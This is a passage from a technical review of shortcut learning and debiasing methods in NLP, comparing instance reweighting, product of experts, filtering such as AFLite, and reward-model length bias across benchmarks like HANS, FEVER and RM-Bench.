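On the Excluder data, reweighting recovered only 2.3 of the 10.9 points lost. As the class-share formula predicts, weights of $1-b$ raised the nearly excluded label's share only from 0.03 to about 0.055. An example with the nearly excluded label has a weight of 0.97 and any other example about 0.52, so the rare examples count less than twice as much as the common ones. The weights are so nearly equal that the effective sample size is still 98% of the original.

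Clark and colleagues also attribute the failure to nearly uniform weights. They present it as an example of why reweighting needs some bias-free examples, but a shortage of them probably isn't the problem here. Nearly 12,000 examples, three percent of the MultiNLI training set, contradict the shortcut, but the $1-b$ rule gives them too little weight.

Weights of $1/b$ would count each of these examples about 16 times as much as the others, which would give every label a third of the total weight. They would also reduce the effective sample size to about 24% of the data, or roughly 94,000 examples. Clark and colleagues didn't test these weights. The product of experts has the same ideal solution and came within 1.6 points of the upper bound, so inverse weights might also have worked well if training had remained stable.

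### Why the product of experts overcompensated

The Dependent data violate the independence assumption behind the product of experts, because only the main model sees the end number. The first number indicates the correct label about 79% of the time overall, so the bias-only model always gives that label a probability of about 79%. This is far too high when the end number is 1, and the main model learns to cancel the error. Clark and colleagues found that the main model, used alone at test time, gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5% on these examples, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

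The same mismatch should cause the opposite error when the end number is 0. The first number is then right 90% of the time, which is more than the 0.79 that the bias-only model assigns, so the main model has to learn part of the shortcut to make up the difference. The table shows the expected size of both errors for sentence pairs that contain no other evidence about the label. An unbiased model would give the indicated label a probability of 33% in both rows.

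| End number | How often the first number is right | Indicated label's share with $1-b$ weights | Main model's ideal probability under product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 68% | 55% |
| 1 | 33% | 11% | 6% |

Both methods therefore encourage the network to follow the first number on most examples and to go against it on the rest. This would explain why their in-distribution accuracy stayed at about 85%, well above the upper bound for a model that ignores the shortcut.

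With the learned-mixin, the network set $g(x)$, which controls how much it relies on the bias-only model, to almost 0 when the end number was 1 and to about 1.9 when it was 0. A value above 1 makes the bias-only prediction more confident, which is appropriate because the first number is more reliable than average when the end number is 0. When the end number was 1, the main model gave the indicated label an average probability of 34.5%, close to the correct 33%.

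### Increasing the shortcut's reliability to 100%

In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang varied the strength of a planted shortcut in SNLI. They began each hypothesis with the name of a label followed by "and". At a "cheating rate" of 90%, they used the correct label's name in 90% of the training examples and a random name in the rest, so the name was right about 93% of the time. In the test set, all the names were random.

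Their bias-only model was a BERT classifier that saw the whole hypothesis, including the planted name. This simulates a developer who suspects the hypothesis but doesn't know which of its features is the problem. With ordinary training, weak shortcuts did little harm, but accuracy fell sharply once the cheating rate passed 60%, with a drop of about 20% at a rate of 90%. With their version of the product of experts, the largest drop was about 5%. However, the debiased models started from a lower accuracy, because the hypothesis also contains useful information that the method discouraged them from learning.

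As a best case, He, Zha and Wang deleted every example in which they had planted the correct name. The remaining names were random, so the shortcut was gone. The resulting model did better than one trained the ordinary way, but its accuracy still fell at high cheating rates because it had less data. At a rate of 90%, only about 55,000 of the 549,000 training examples remained. A developer couldn't do this with a natural shortcut. Deleting every example whose name matches its label would also remove those where a random name matches by chance, leaving only examples with the wrong name.

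At a cheating rate of 100%, no training example conflicts with the shortcut, and no model did better than guessing on the test set. Reweighting would fail too, because it also needs conflicting examples. He, Zha and Wang conclude that the developer needs more information, for instance from new or altered examples.

### Recent experiments without conflicting examples

Several recent studies cover this extreme case, and the methods that succeed all add information that isn't in the labels. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a skin-image dataset with a colourful patch in every benign image and in no malignant one. The researchers added this information by penalizing the network for using either the presence or the absence of the patch. On images without the bias, its average accuracy matched that of a model trained on unbiased data.

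Another approach is to create the missing examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that group DRO can't run if one of the groups is empty, but counterfactual knowledge distillation can. This method edits each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a human expert or an unbiased model then judges the result. If the edit changed only the shortcut, the new image keeps the original label and joins the training set as a conflicting example. This method was the most consistently effective in their tests, which had very few conflicting examples but not zero. They also found that a shortage of conflicting examples in the validation data made it hard to choose training settings reliably.

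In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed the training instructions instead of the examples. They filtered restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on these reviews, with an added instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance. At test time they left this instruction out and reversed the correlation. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, while instructions that named an unrelated concept did much worse.

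This resembles the product of experts, because the instruction accounts for the shortcut during training and is removed afterwards. It also requires the developer to know the shortcut, and more specific instructions worked better. The task was easier in one respect than the extreme case in SNLI, because ambiance only showed whether the score was in the upper or lower range. The model still had to learn from the rest of the review to predict the exact score.

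### Planted shortcuts in newer reweighting and language-model studies

Reweighting still works well on some planted shortcuts. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests it on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task is to decide whether a digit is at least 5 and the shortcut is colour. The method compares the training images with a small validation set whose groups are labelled, and gives more weight to those that resemble validation images in which colour conflicts with the label. It doesn't use a bias-only model. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 3.4% with ordinary training to 72.5%. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would score only about 75%.

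Jo and colleagues also point out that methods that give more weight to high-loss examples give extra weight to mislabelled ones, which tend to have high losses. The $1-b$ rule has a similar weakness. If an annotator mislabels an aligned example, the shortcut contradicts the recorded label, and the example gets a large weight.

Larger language models can also learn to rely heavily on a planted shortcut. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* describes fine-tuning six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge solutions to maths problems. Each input ended with an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". One of the opinions appeared with 95% of the solutions that had one label and 5% of those that had the other. When this relationship was reversed in the test data, the average AUC was between 0.06 and 0.08, far below the 0.5 of random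 guessing. Training on balanced data gave 0.69 to 0.79. The experiment didn't include reweighting, so it doesn't show whether weights would solve the problem.

### Adding a second, hidden shortcut

Removing one shortcut can increase a network's reliance on another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two shortcuts in each of six tasks and debiased BERT against only one. The targeted shortcut was a particular word or number in the input, and the hidden one was a match between parts of the input's two sequences. Each cell of the table gives the result for ordinary training, then the result for reweighting. Reliance is how closely the model's predictions follow a shortcut, where 0.5 means not at all. Accuracy is for test data with neither shortcut.

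| Task | Reliance on targeted shortcut | Reliance on hidden shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99, 0.50 | 0.53, 0.59 | 94.5%, 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.61, 0.90 | 83.0%, 80.1% |
| Test sums for divisibility | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.69, 1.00 | 49.9%, 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.75, 1.00 | 67.6%, 67.1% |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" | 0.85, 0.49 | 0.64, 0.90 | 100%, 99.7% |
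| Resolve pronouns using common sense | 0.92, 0.47 | 0.73, 1.00 | 50.2%, 51.1% |

Reliance on the hidden shortcut rose in all six tasks, and accuracy hardly improved in any. A test for the targeted shortcut alone would miss this and suggest complete success on every task. The product of experts also increased reliance on the hidden shortcut, though much less for the sums (0.63) and the logic task (0.75). Ravichander and colleagues found the same pattern with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) acknowledges this risk for a different family of methods, which penalize the use of specified features.

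Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the experiment with only the targeted shortcut present. Reweighting raised accuracy at comparing two numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%, but accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed near 50%. Removing a shortcut helps only if the network can learn the task from the remaining information. In further tests on synonyms and antonyms, reweighting and the product of experts worked better as the dataset grew.

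### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

A planted number has no meaning, so a model loses no useful information by ignoring it, but natural shortcuts are often partly valid. In SNLI, for example, the word "not" is a superficial sign of contradiction, but it also changes what a sentence means. Experiments with meaningless tokens can't measure how much useful information a method discards along with such a shortcut. The lower starting accuracy in He, Zha and Wang's experiment suggests that this loss can matter.

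Planting a shortcut also makes the bias-only model unusually accurate. In the experiments by Clark and colleagues, the model had to learn the label frequencies for only three numbers, each found in many thousands of examples. With a natural shortcut, a developer has to guess which features to include in the bias-only model, and its probabilities may be poorly calibrated. Natural shortcuts can also overlap, and a dataset may contain more than the two that Ravichander and colleagues planted.

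The upper bound applies only to the planted shortcut. MultiNLI's natural shortcuts remain in both the training and test data, so the model that scored 78.9% could still use them. With pretrained models, experimenters don't fully control even the planted shortcut's strength. Before fine-tuning, the language models in the maths experiment had an average AUC of 0.11 on the reversed test, so they already tended to follow the stated opinion.

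The ranking of methods can also change. The learned-mixin matched or beat reweighting on all three of Clark and colleagues' planted shortcuts, but reweighting beat it when they trained BERT and tested it on HANS.

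## Tests on challenge sets for natural shortcuts

The usual test of reweighting on a natural shortcut is to train BERT on MultiNLI and test it on HANS, where word overlap does not predict entailment. Clark and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2% with weights of $1-b$, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. Their bias-only model was a linear classifier with five features, such as whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. It had to give the neutral and contradiction labels equal probability, so it could only learn to separate entailment from the other two labels.

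Two later studies ran similar tests. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the debiased focal loss, which squares the $1-b$ weights. Liu and colleagues used the original $1-b$ weights and reused Clark and colleagues' bias-only predictions. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Study | Training | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Clark and colleagues | Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
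| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 61.9 | 84.5 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Focal loss | 69.3 | 84.0 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 66.3 | 84.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary | 63.8 | 83.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Reweighting | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Product of experts | 71.0 | 82.8 |

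Reweighting gained between 5 and 8 points on HANS in all three studies and changed MultiNLI accuracy by less than a point. It did better than the product of experts in two studies and worse in the third, even though the third used the same bias-only predictions as the first. So the gain over ordinary training looks real, but it is unclear whether reweighting is better than the product of experts.

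The gain also depends on the main model. When Clark and colleagues trained an older recurrent network with reweighting, its HANS accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 52.9%, and it lost 1.7 points on MultiNLI. MultiNLI has only a few hundred examples that contradict the overlap shortcut, and BERT can probably learn more from them because it already learned a lot about sentence structure during pretraining.

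### Shortcuts in the hypothesis or the claim

Researchers have also tested reweighting on shortcuts that lie in one part of the input. Schuster and colleagues trained models on FEVER with their phrase-balancing weights and tested them on the newly written pairs in FEVER Symmetric. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the focal loss with bias-only models that saw only the claim or the hypothesis. Each table cell gives accuracy on the challenge set, with in-distribution accuracy in parentheses. ESIM and InferSent are older networks without BERT's pretraining.

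| Study | Model | Challenge set | Ordinary | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | BERT | New FEVER pairs | 58.3 (86.2) | 61.6 (84.6) |
| Schuster and colleagues | ESIM | New FEVER pairs | 55.9 (80.8) | 59.3 (76.0) |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | FEVER Symmetric | 56.5 (86.0) | 64.0 (83.1) |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | SNLI hard subset | 80.5 (90.5) | 83.0 (89.6) |
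| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | InferSent | SNLI hard subset | 68.9 (84.2) | 73.1 (73.5) |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | MultiNLI hard subset | 77.6 (84.5) | 78.9 (84.9) |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | InferSent | MultiNLI hard subset | 56.5 (70.0) | 59.1 (61.1) |

Every challenge score rose, but the FEVER test is small. Its 717 new pairs come from 239 original pairs, and BERT's 3.3-point gain in the first row amounts to about 24 of the new pairs.

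The weaker networks lost much more accuracy for similar gains. On SNLI, InferSent gained 4.1 points on the hard subset and lost 10.7 on the full test set. Its two scores after reweighting are almost equal, so it did about as well when the hypothesis alone revealed the answer as when it didn't. If the hard subset is a third of the test set, InferSent's accuracy on the easy examples fell from about 92% to 74%, and BERT's only from about 95% to 93%. BERT could apparently solve most of the easy examples without the shortcut. An exponent of 2 can also overcorrect, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that larger exponents reduced InferSent's in-distribution accuracy more.

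### Why the weights did little for question answering

Clark and colleagues also tried reweighting on two tasks in which the network answers a question by selecting words from a passage. It had almost no effect on either. Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. This causes errors in networks that just look for the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

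The bias-only model chose a sentence by its overlap with the question, giving more importance to rare words. With weights from this model, the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) went from 42.5 to 42.7 on one version of the test and from 53.9 to 53.8 on the other. Weights from a second bias-only model, designed with the test's construction in mind, lowered both scores by about a point. With the same model, the product of experts raised them by 4.6 and 3.8 points, though its score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 78.6.

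Clark and colleagues built the other task, TriviaQA-CP, by removing all questions about either people or locations from the training data and testing on those questions. Reweighting lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 41.2% to 40.1% for locations and raised it from 39.7% to 40.0% for people. On VQA-CP, it gained less than a point.

The in-distribution scores on both question-answering datasets moved by about 0.1 points, which suggests that the weights hardly affected training. The $1-b$ formula probably explains this. The bias-only model for SQuAD gives the same score to every word in a sentence. Even if it puts all its probability on the right sentence, each word in a 25-word sentence gets only 0.04, so all the weights are between 0.96 and 1. The product of experts instead depends on the ratios between the words' probabilities, which can still be large. In TriviaQA-CP, the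 removal of all location questions also means that very few training examples can have a location as the answer, so almost nothing conflicts with the shortcut.

A different form of reweighting did help on Adversarial SQuAD. *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2023) trains a small second network to choose the weights, without a bias-only model. This network is trained to maximize the main model's weighted loss, so it gives more weight to examples on which the main model has a high loss, while the main model is trained to minimize the same weighted loss. With BERT, the method raised the two Adversarial SQuAD scores from 54.1 to 57.4 and from 59.0 to 62.1, but lowered the ordinary SQuAD score from 88.7 to 86.5. The earlier failure was therefore probably due to the $1-b$ formula and not to weighting in general.

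### Whether the gains transfer to other shortcuts

A model that no longer relies on one shortcut may do worse on tests of another. Liu and colleagues reweighted MultiNLI to correct for word overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length, one at a time, and ran each resulting BERT model on the same tests. The last two columns of the table show results for two ways of combining the corrections. All figures are accuracies, except the average for other datasets, which includes one correlation score.

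| Test | Ordinary | Overlap | Hypothesis | Length | Weights multiplied | Three models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 54.6 | 72.5 |
| SNLI hard subset | 72.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Misleading phrases | 73.9 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Misleading word pairs | 65.4 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
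| Sentences swapped | 82.6 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Average of four other datasets | 58.0 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

The weights against overlap raised the score on HANS by 5.4 points but lowered it on four of the other challenge sets and on the four outside datasets. Most of these losses are small, and the largest, 3.3 points, amounts to about 12 pairs in a set of about 370. Still, the results don't suggest that the model became better at inference in general.

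Weighting examples to counter sentence-length bias lowered accuracy by 6.9 points on HANS and 3.2 on MultiNLI. This is surprising, because the length model was only 41.3% accurate. If its probabilities were mostly close to one third, the weights were nearly equal and should have had little effect on the results. Variation between training runs may account for part of the drop. The correction also had little room to help, since ordinary BERT already scored 82.2% on the length-mismatch test, close to its accuracy on MultiNLI.

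Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve datasets. The focal loss improved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points on ten of them. It didn't help on the two MultiNLI sets, which contain much the same shortcuts as SNLI. However, they chose the exponent separately for each dataset using labelled examples from it, which a developer can't do without knowing where the model will be used.

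### Correcting several shortcuts at once

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, multiplying the three sets of weights lowered HANS accuracy to 54.6%, worse than any of the three corrections alone. Multiplication makes the weights very unequal and can correct twice for the same shortcut. Training three separately reweighted models and combining their predictions reached 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MultiNLI. Some of this improvement probably comes from combining models, which tends to raise accuracy even without reweighting. Using three models also triples the computation needed for each prediction.

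Averaging the bias-only predictions before computing the weights takes less compute, because there is still only one main model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried this with two shortcuts, hypothesis-only cues and overlap. Weighting against hypothesis-only cues alone gave 60.6% accuracy on HANS, slightly below ordinary training, and weighting against overlap alone raised accuracy on the MultiNLI hard subset by only 0.1 points. With the averaged predictions, BERT scored 69.1% on HANS and 78.4% on the hard subset, close to the best result for each separate correction. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was unchanged.

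Correcting only one shortcut can also lower accuracy with methods that don't reweight instances. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on shortcuts one after another. The first intervention lowered HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%, and accuracy reached 62.3% only after six interventions.

### Bias-only models that need no named shortcut

The methods so far require the developer to know the shortcut. Utama and colleagues avoid this by using the briefly trained copy of the main network described earlier, on the theory that networks learn shortcuts first. They tested the theory by adding a number to 30% of the hypotheses in MultiNLI. The number usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT was right on almost all examples whose number matched the label and wrong on almost all whose number didn't.

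A model saved early in ordinary training isn't a good bias-only model, because its predictions are too uncertain. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its chosen labels a probability of only about 0.4. Utama and colleagues settled on three passes over 2,000 examples, which produced much more confident predictions.

The resulting model seems to use the known shortcuts. Utama and colleagues trained ten such models on different random samples. Accuracy was 79% to 85% on MultiNLI examples that a simple overlap model gets right and 56% to 59% on the others. For hypothesis-only cues, the corresponding ranges were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. In one rare case, training failed and the model predicted labels at random, but a developer could easily notice this and try another sample.

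BERT trained with weights from this general model reached 68.6% accuracy on HANS, almost matching the 69.2% that Clark and colleagues got by targeting overlap. But its MultiNLI accuracy was about 2 points lower than theirs, probably because the general model down-weights more of the data.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, use a small network instead of a small dataset. Their bias-only model, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million and trains on all of MultiNLI. It learned the two best-known shortcuts by itself. Of the 1,000 confidently wrong training predictions they examined, 43% were contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and another 43% were entailment for a pair with many shared words.

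Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT in a product of experts, though its predictions could just as well be used to compute instance weights. The table shows results for the two halves of HANS separately. In the fourth row, the training loss also includes some of the ordinary loss.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
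| BERT with TinyBERT as bias-only model | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| The same, with some ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |
| BERT with a 41-million-parameter bias-only model | 28 | 3 | 97 |

Debiasing with TinyBERT more than doubled BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, but accuracy on the entailed pairs fell by 17 points. The overall HANS score rose from about 62% to 69%, so it doesn't show this loss. In the last row, the bias-only model was good enough at the task that BERT learned to avoid correct answers. BERT then did worse than guessing on MultiNLI and labeled nearly every HANS pair non-entailed. Sanh and colleagues found a suitable size for the bias-only model by trying several.

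Later methods improved on these scores. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, trained a separate yes-or-no bias-only model for each label. They found that a single model choosing among all the labels learns the shortcuts more slowly and the real task sooner, which makes it worse at identifying aligned examples. BERT trained in a product of experts with the yes-or-no models reached 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MultiNLI.

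The minimax weights of Korakakis and Vlachos did about as well on HANS and reduced in-distribution accuracy less. HANS accuracy rose from 62.6% to 72.8%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.6%. The method adds a constant to every weight so that easy examples always contribute to training. Without the constant, the challenge scores were similar but in-distribution accuracy fell considerably more. This supports the concern that down-weighting easy examples too far discards useful training data.

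### Variation between runs and tuning on the test set

HANS scores vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Clark and colleagues noticed this with BERT and suspected that their ensemble methods increased the variation. Sanh and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.2 points on the non-entailed half of HANS over six runs of ordinary training, but only 0.3 points on MultiNLI. Two models can therefore score about the same on ordinary test data and very differently on HANS.

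The variation can be larger for a single type of HANS pair. *UNMASK* (2026) reports three runs of BERT on non-entailed pairs whose sentences share words in a different order. Accuracy averaged 9.5% (standard deviation 9.8 points) with ordinary training, 54.3% (18.9) with the product of experts and 55.5% (18.5) with a version that adds inverse weights. Debiasing clearly improved accuracy, but the three runs varied too much to tell whether the added weights helped.

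Across the four runs that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged, the overall HANS score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points with ordinary training and 0.2 with the focal loss. A 7-point gain is much larger than this variation, but the 1.3-point difference that Clark and colleagues found between reweighting and the product of experts is not.

Choosing settings on the test set can also inflate scores. To match the tuning that Clark and colleagues had done for the learned-mixin, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried five exponents for the focal loss and kept the one that did best on HANS. This raised the HANS score from 69.3% to 72.0%, a gain about as large as the difference between many competing methods, and lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 82.8%. The learned-mixin may benefit even more from such tuning, because its best penalty strength ranged from 0.005 to 2 across the tests.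 Its 9.3-point gain on Adversarial SQuAD, the largest on that test, relies on a penalty chosen this way. Utama and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing all their settings from the training data.

Scores on FEVER Symmetric are also hard to compare across papers. Sanh and colleagues report 55.1% for ordinary BERT, while Utama and colleagues report 63.1%. Jeon and colleagues list the method of Sanh and colleagues at 65.7%, but the original paper reports 57.9% for the same combination of losses. Different versions of the test set probably explain much of this variation, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

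### Larger language models

Larger pretrained models rely less on word overlap even without debiasing. Liu and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, BERT scored 63.8% on HANS, BERT-large scored 70.4%, and RoBERTa-large, which is similar in size to BERT-large but better pretrained, scored 80.0%. Changing the model thus helped more than applying any of the reweighting methods to BERT.

Reweighting can still improve results. The minimax weights raised BERT-large from 71.6% to 77.3% on HANS and RoBERTa-large from 74.9% to 79.1%. But the reweighted RoBERTa-large did slightly worse than the ordinary one that Liu and colleagues trained, so training details may matter as much as the weights. The gain was much larger on PAWS, the word-overlap test for paraphrases, where RoBERTa-large improved from 38.8% to 56.6%.

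Scale hasn't removed the overlap shortcut. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports HANS results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT. When prompted, the model correctly classified 98.9% of entailed pairs and 42.3% of non-entailed pairs. It makes fewer errors than BERT, but they follow the same pattern.

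Recent work on language models often replaces the bias-only model with another signal. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses each training example's gradients to compute a score $S$. The score is meant to measure how strongly the example encourages shortcuts such as keyword matching or memorized answers. The example's weight is $e^{-\lambda S}$, so a larger $\lambda$ down-weights high-scoring examples more.

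Other methods don't change the trained model. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* describes using a second model to rewrite each test input with different values of the shortcut, then averaging the language model's predictions over the rewrites. The results came close to those of fine-tuning on balanced data. But the best weights for the average depend on the training distribution, so a developer generally can't determine them from the trained model and unlabelled test inputs.

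A recent result provides only weak evidence for reweighting. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that a 14-million-parameter model kept 89.1% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training, while its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45%. Despite its name, the method is a form of reweighting that divides each example's loss by a power of the hypothesis-only model's highest probability, regardless of which label receives it.

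This is a serious flaw, because the weight depends only on the hypothesis, not on the correct label. A hypothesis containing "nobody" gets the same low weight whether it is a contradiction or a rare exception. The proportions of the labels among such hypotheses therefore stay the same, and the shortcut predicts the label as well as before. The paper also gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. It labels its test of different settings as simulated, and it doesn't use a challenge set for its main result.

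### Reward models

Shortcuts also affect reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it to produce better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of the pairs in open datasets. Reward models trained on these pairs turn this mild tendency into a strong preference for length.

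Choosing between two responses is a two-label problem, so the earlier formula for effective sample size applies. Even if length predicts the preferred response 63% of the time, weights that fully balance the data leave an effective sample size of 93% of the original. Balancing length would therefore reduce the effective sample size much less than balancing the strong cues in SNLI.

Wang and colleagues reweight training pairs without using a bias-only model. They train an ordinary reward model, then sample many slightly different versions of it. If the versions that fit a training pair better also tend to do better on a test where style is misleading, giving that pair more weight should improve the model on that test. They estimate each pair's effect as the covariance between its loss and the test loss across the sampled versions. They then calculate the weights that should produce the change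 they want and retrain the model.

The main test is RM-Bench. On its Easy split, the better response is longer or more heavily formatted, and on its Hard split, the better response is plainer. On the Normal split, the two responses have the same style. The table gives accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter reward model, averaged over five runs. The first set of weights targets the three splits, and the second targets each split separately in five subject areas.

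| Test | Ordinary | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench average | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on the Normal split fell slightly, so the model seems to have stopped relying on style without getting better at judging content. The losses on RM-Bench also determined the weights, so its results are probably optimistic. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, both sets of weights lowered accuracy.

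Two further findings are useful for reweighting in general. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter models in the same family, so a developer could compute them once on a smaller model. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang and colleagues could also trace a side effect, lower accuracy on some safety questions, to a small class of pairs and confirm the cause by experiment.

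Other researchers have adapted methods from text classification to the length shortcut. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes a product of experts whose bias-only model receives the response with random noise added, which obscures its meaning but not its length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines length-balanced sampling of the training pairs with a penalty for rewarding length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) explicitly models the relationship between length and reward. It reports that accuracy differs less between pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

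*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) targets several shortcuts, including length, tone and flattery. Its method penalizes the correlation between these features and the reward instead of weighting examples. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter model's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Yet its accuracy was 90.6% on the Easy split and 46.9% on the Hard split, so style still had a large influence on which response it preferred. A model can still favour the longer of two answers to the same question when the correlation between length and reward across all responses is close to zero.

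## How data filtering and adversarial training work, and their results alone

Data filtering is cruder than reweighting because it either keeps or deletes each example. Adversarial training restricts what the network's encoder can represent and leaves the examples unchanged.

### How AFLite chooses what to delete

Deleting examples by hand requires a list of suspicious phrases. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, needs no such list. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it while building a set of common-sense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then applied it to existing datasets. The settings below are the ones they used to cut SNLI to its smallest filtered version:

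1. Fine-tune a network such as RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data, and set that 10% aside.
2. Use this network to turn each remaining example into an embedding, a list of numbers that stays fixed from then on.
3. Choose 50,000 of the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings, and record its predictions for all the others. Do this 64 times.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
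5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to 10,000 at once, but only if they score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach that threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Because the embeddings are fixed, each round trains only linear classifiers, which takes little compute. An earlier form of adversarial filtering retrained a large network in every round.

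Le Bras and colleagues define the ideal result as the subset, of at least a chosen size, on which such classifiers have the lowest expected held-out accuracy. For a subset $S$ with predictability scores $s_i$, that accuracy is just the average score:

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} s_i$$

Comparing every possible subset to find the best one is infeasible. AFLite instead finds a good subset by deleting the examples with the highest scores. Each deletion changes the scores of the remaining examples, so AFLite has to recompute them.

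A small example shows why the repetition matters. Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label on 800 of 1,000 two-label examples, and nothing else in the embeddings predicts the label. Almost every linear classifier will learn the shortcut, so the 800 aligned examples score about 1 and the 200 conflicting ones about 0. Deleting everything above 0.75 in one pass would leave only the conflicting examples, where the shortcut perfectly predicts the opposite label. If AFLite instead deletes 50 examples at a time and rescores the rest, the aligned examples keep scoring about 1 until they barely outnumber the conflicting ones. Different classifiers then link the shortcut to different labels, so the scores drop below the threshold and the deletion stops. About 400 examples remain, the same number as with down-sampling.

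Le Bras and colleagues compared the full AFLite procedure on SNLI with a version that uses one model and one pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the one-pass subset and 62.6% on an AFLite subset of the same size, so the single pass removed fewer predictable patterns.

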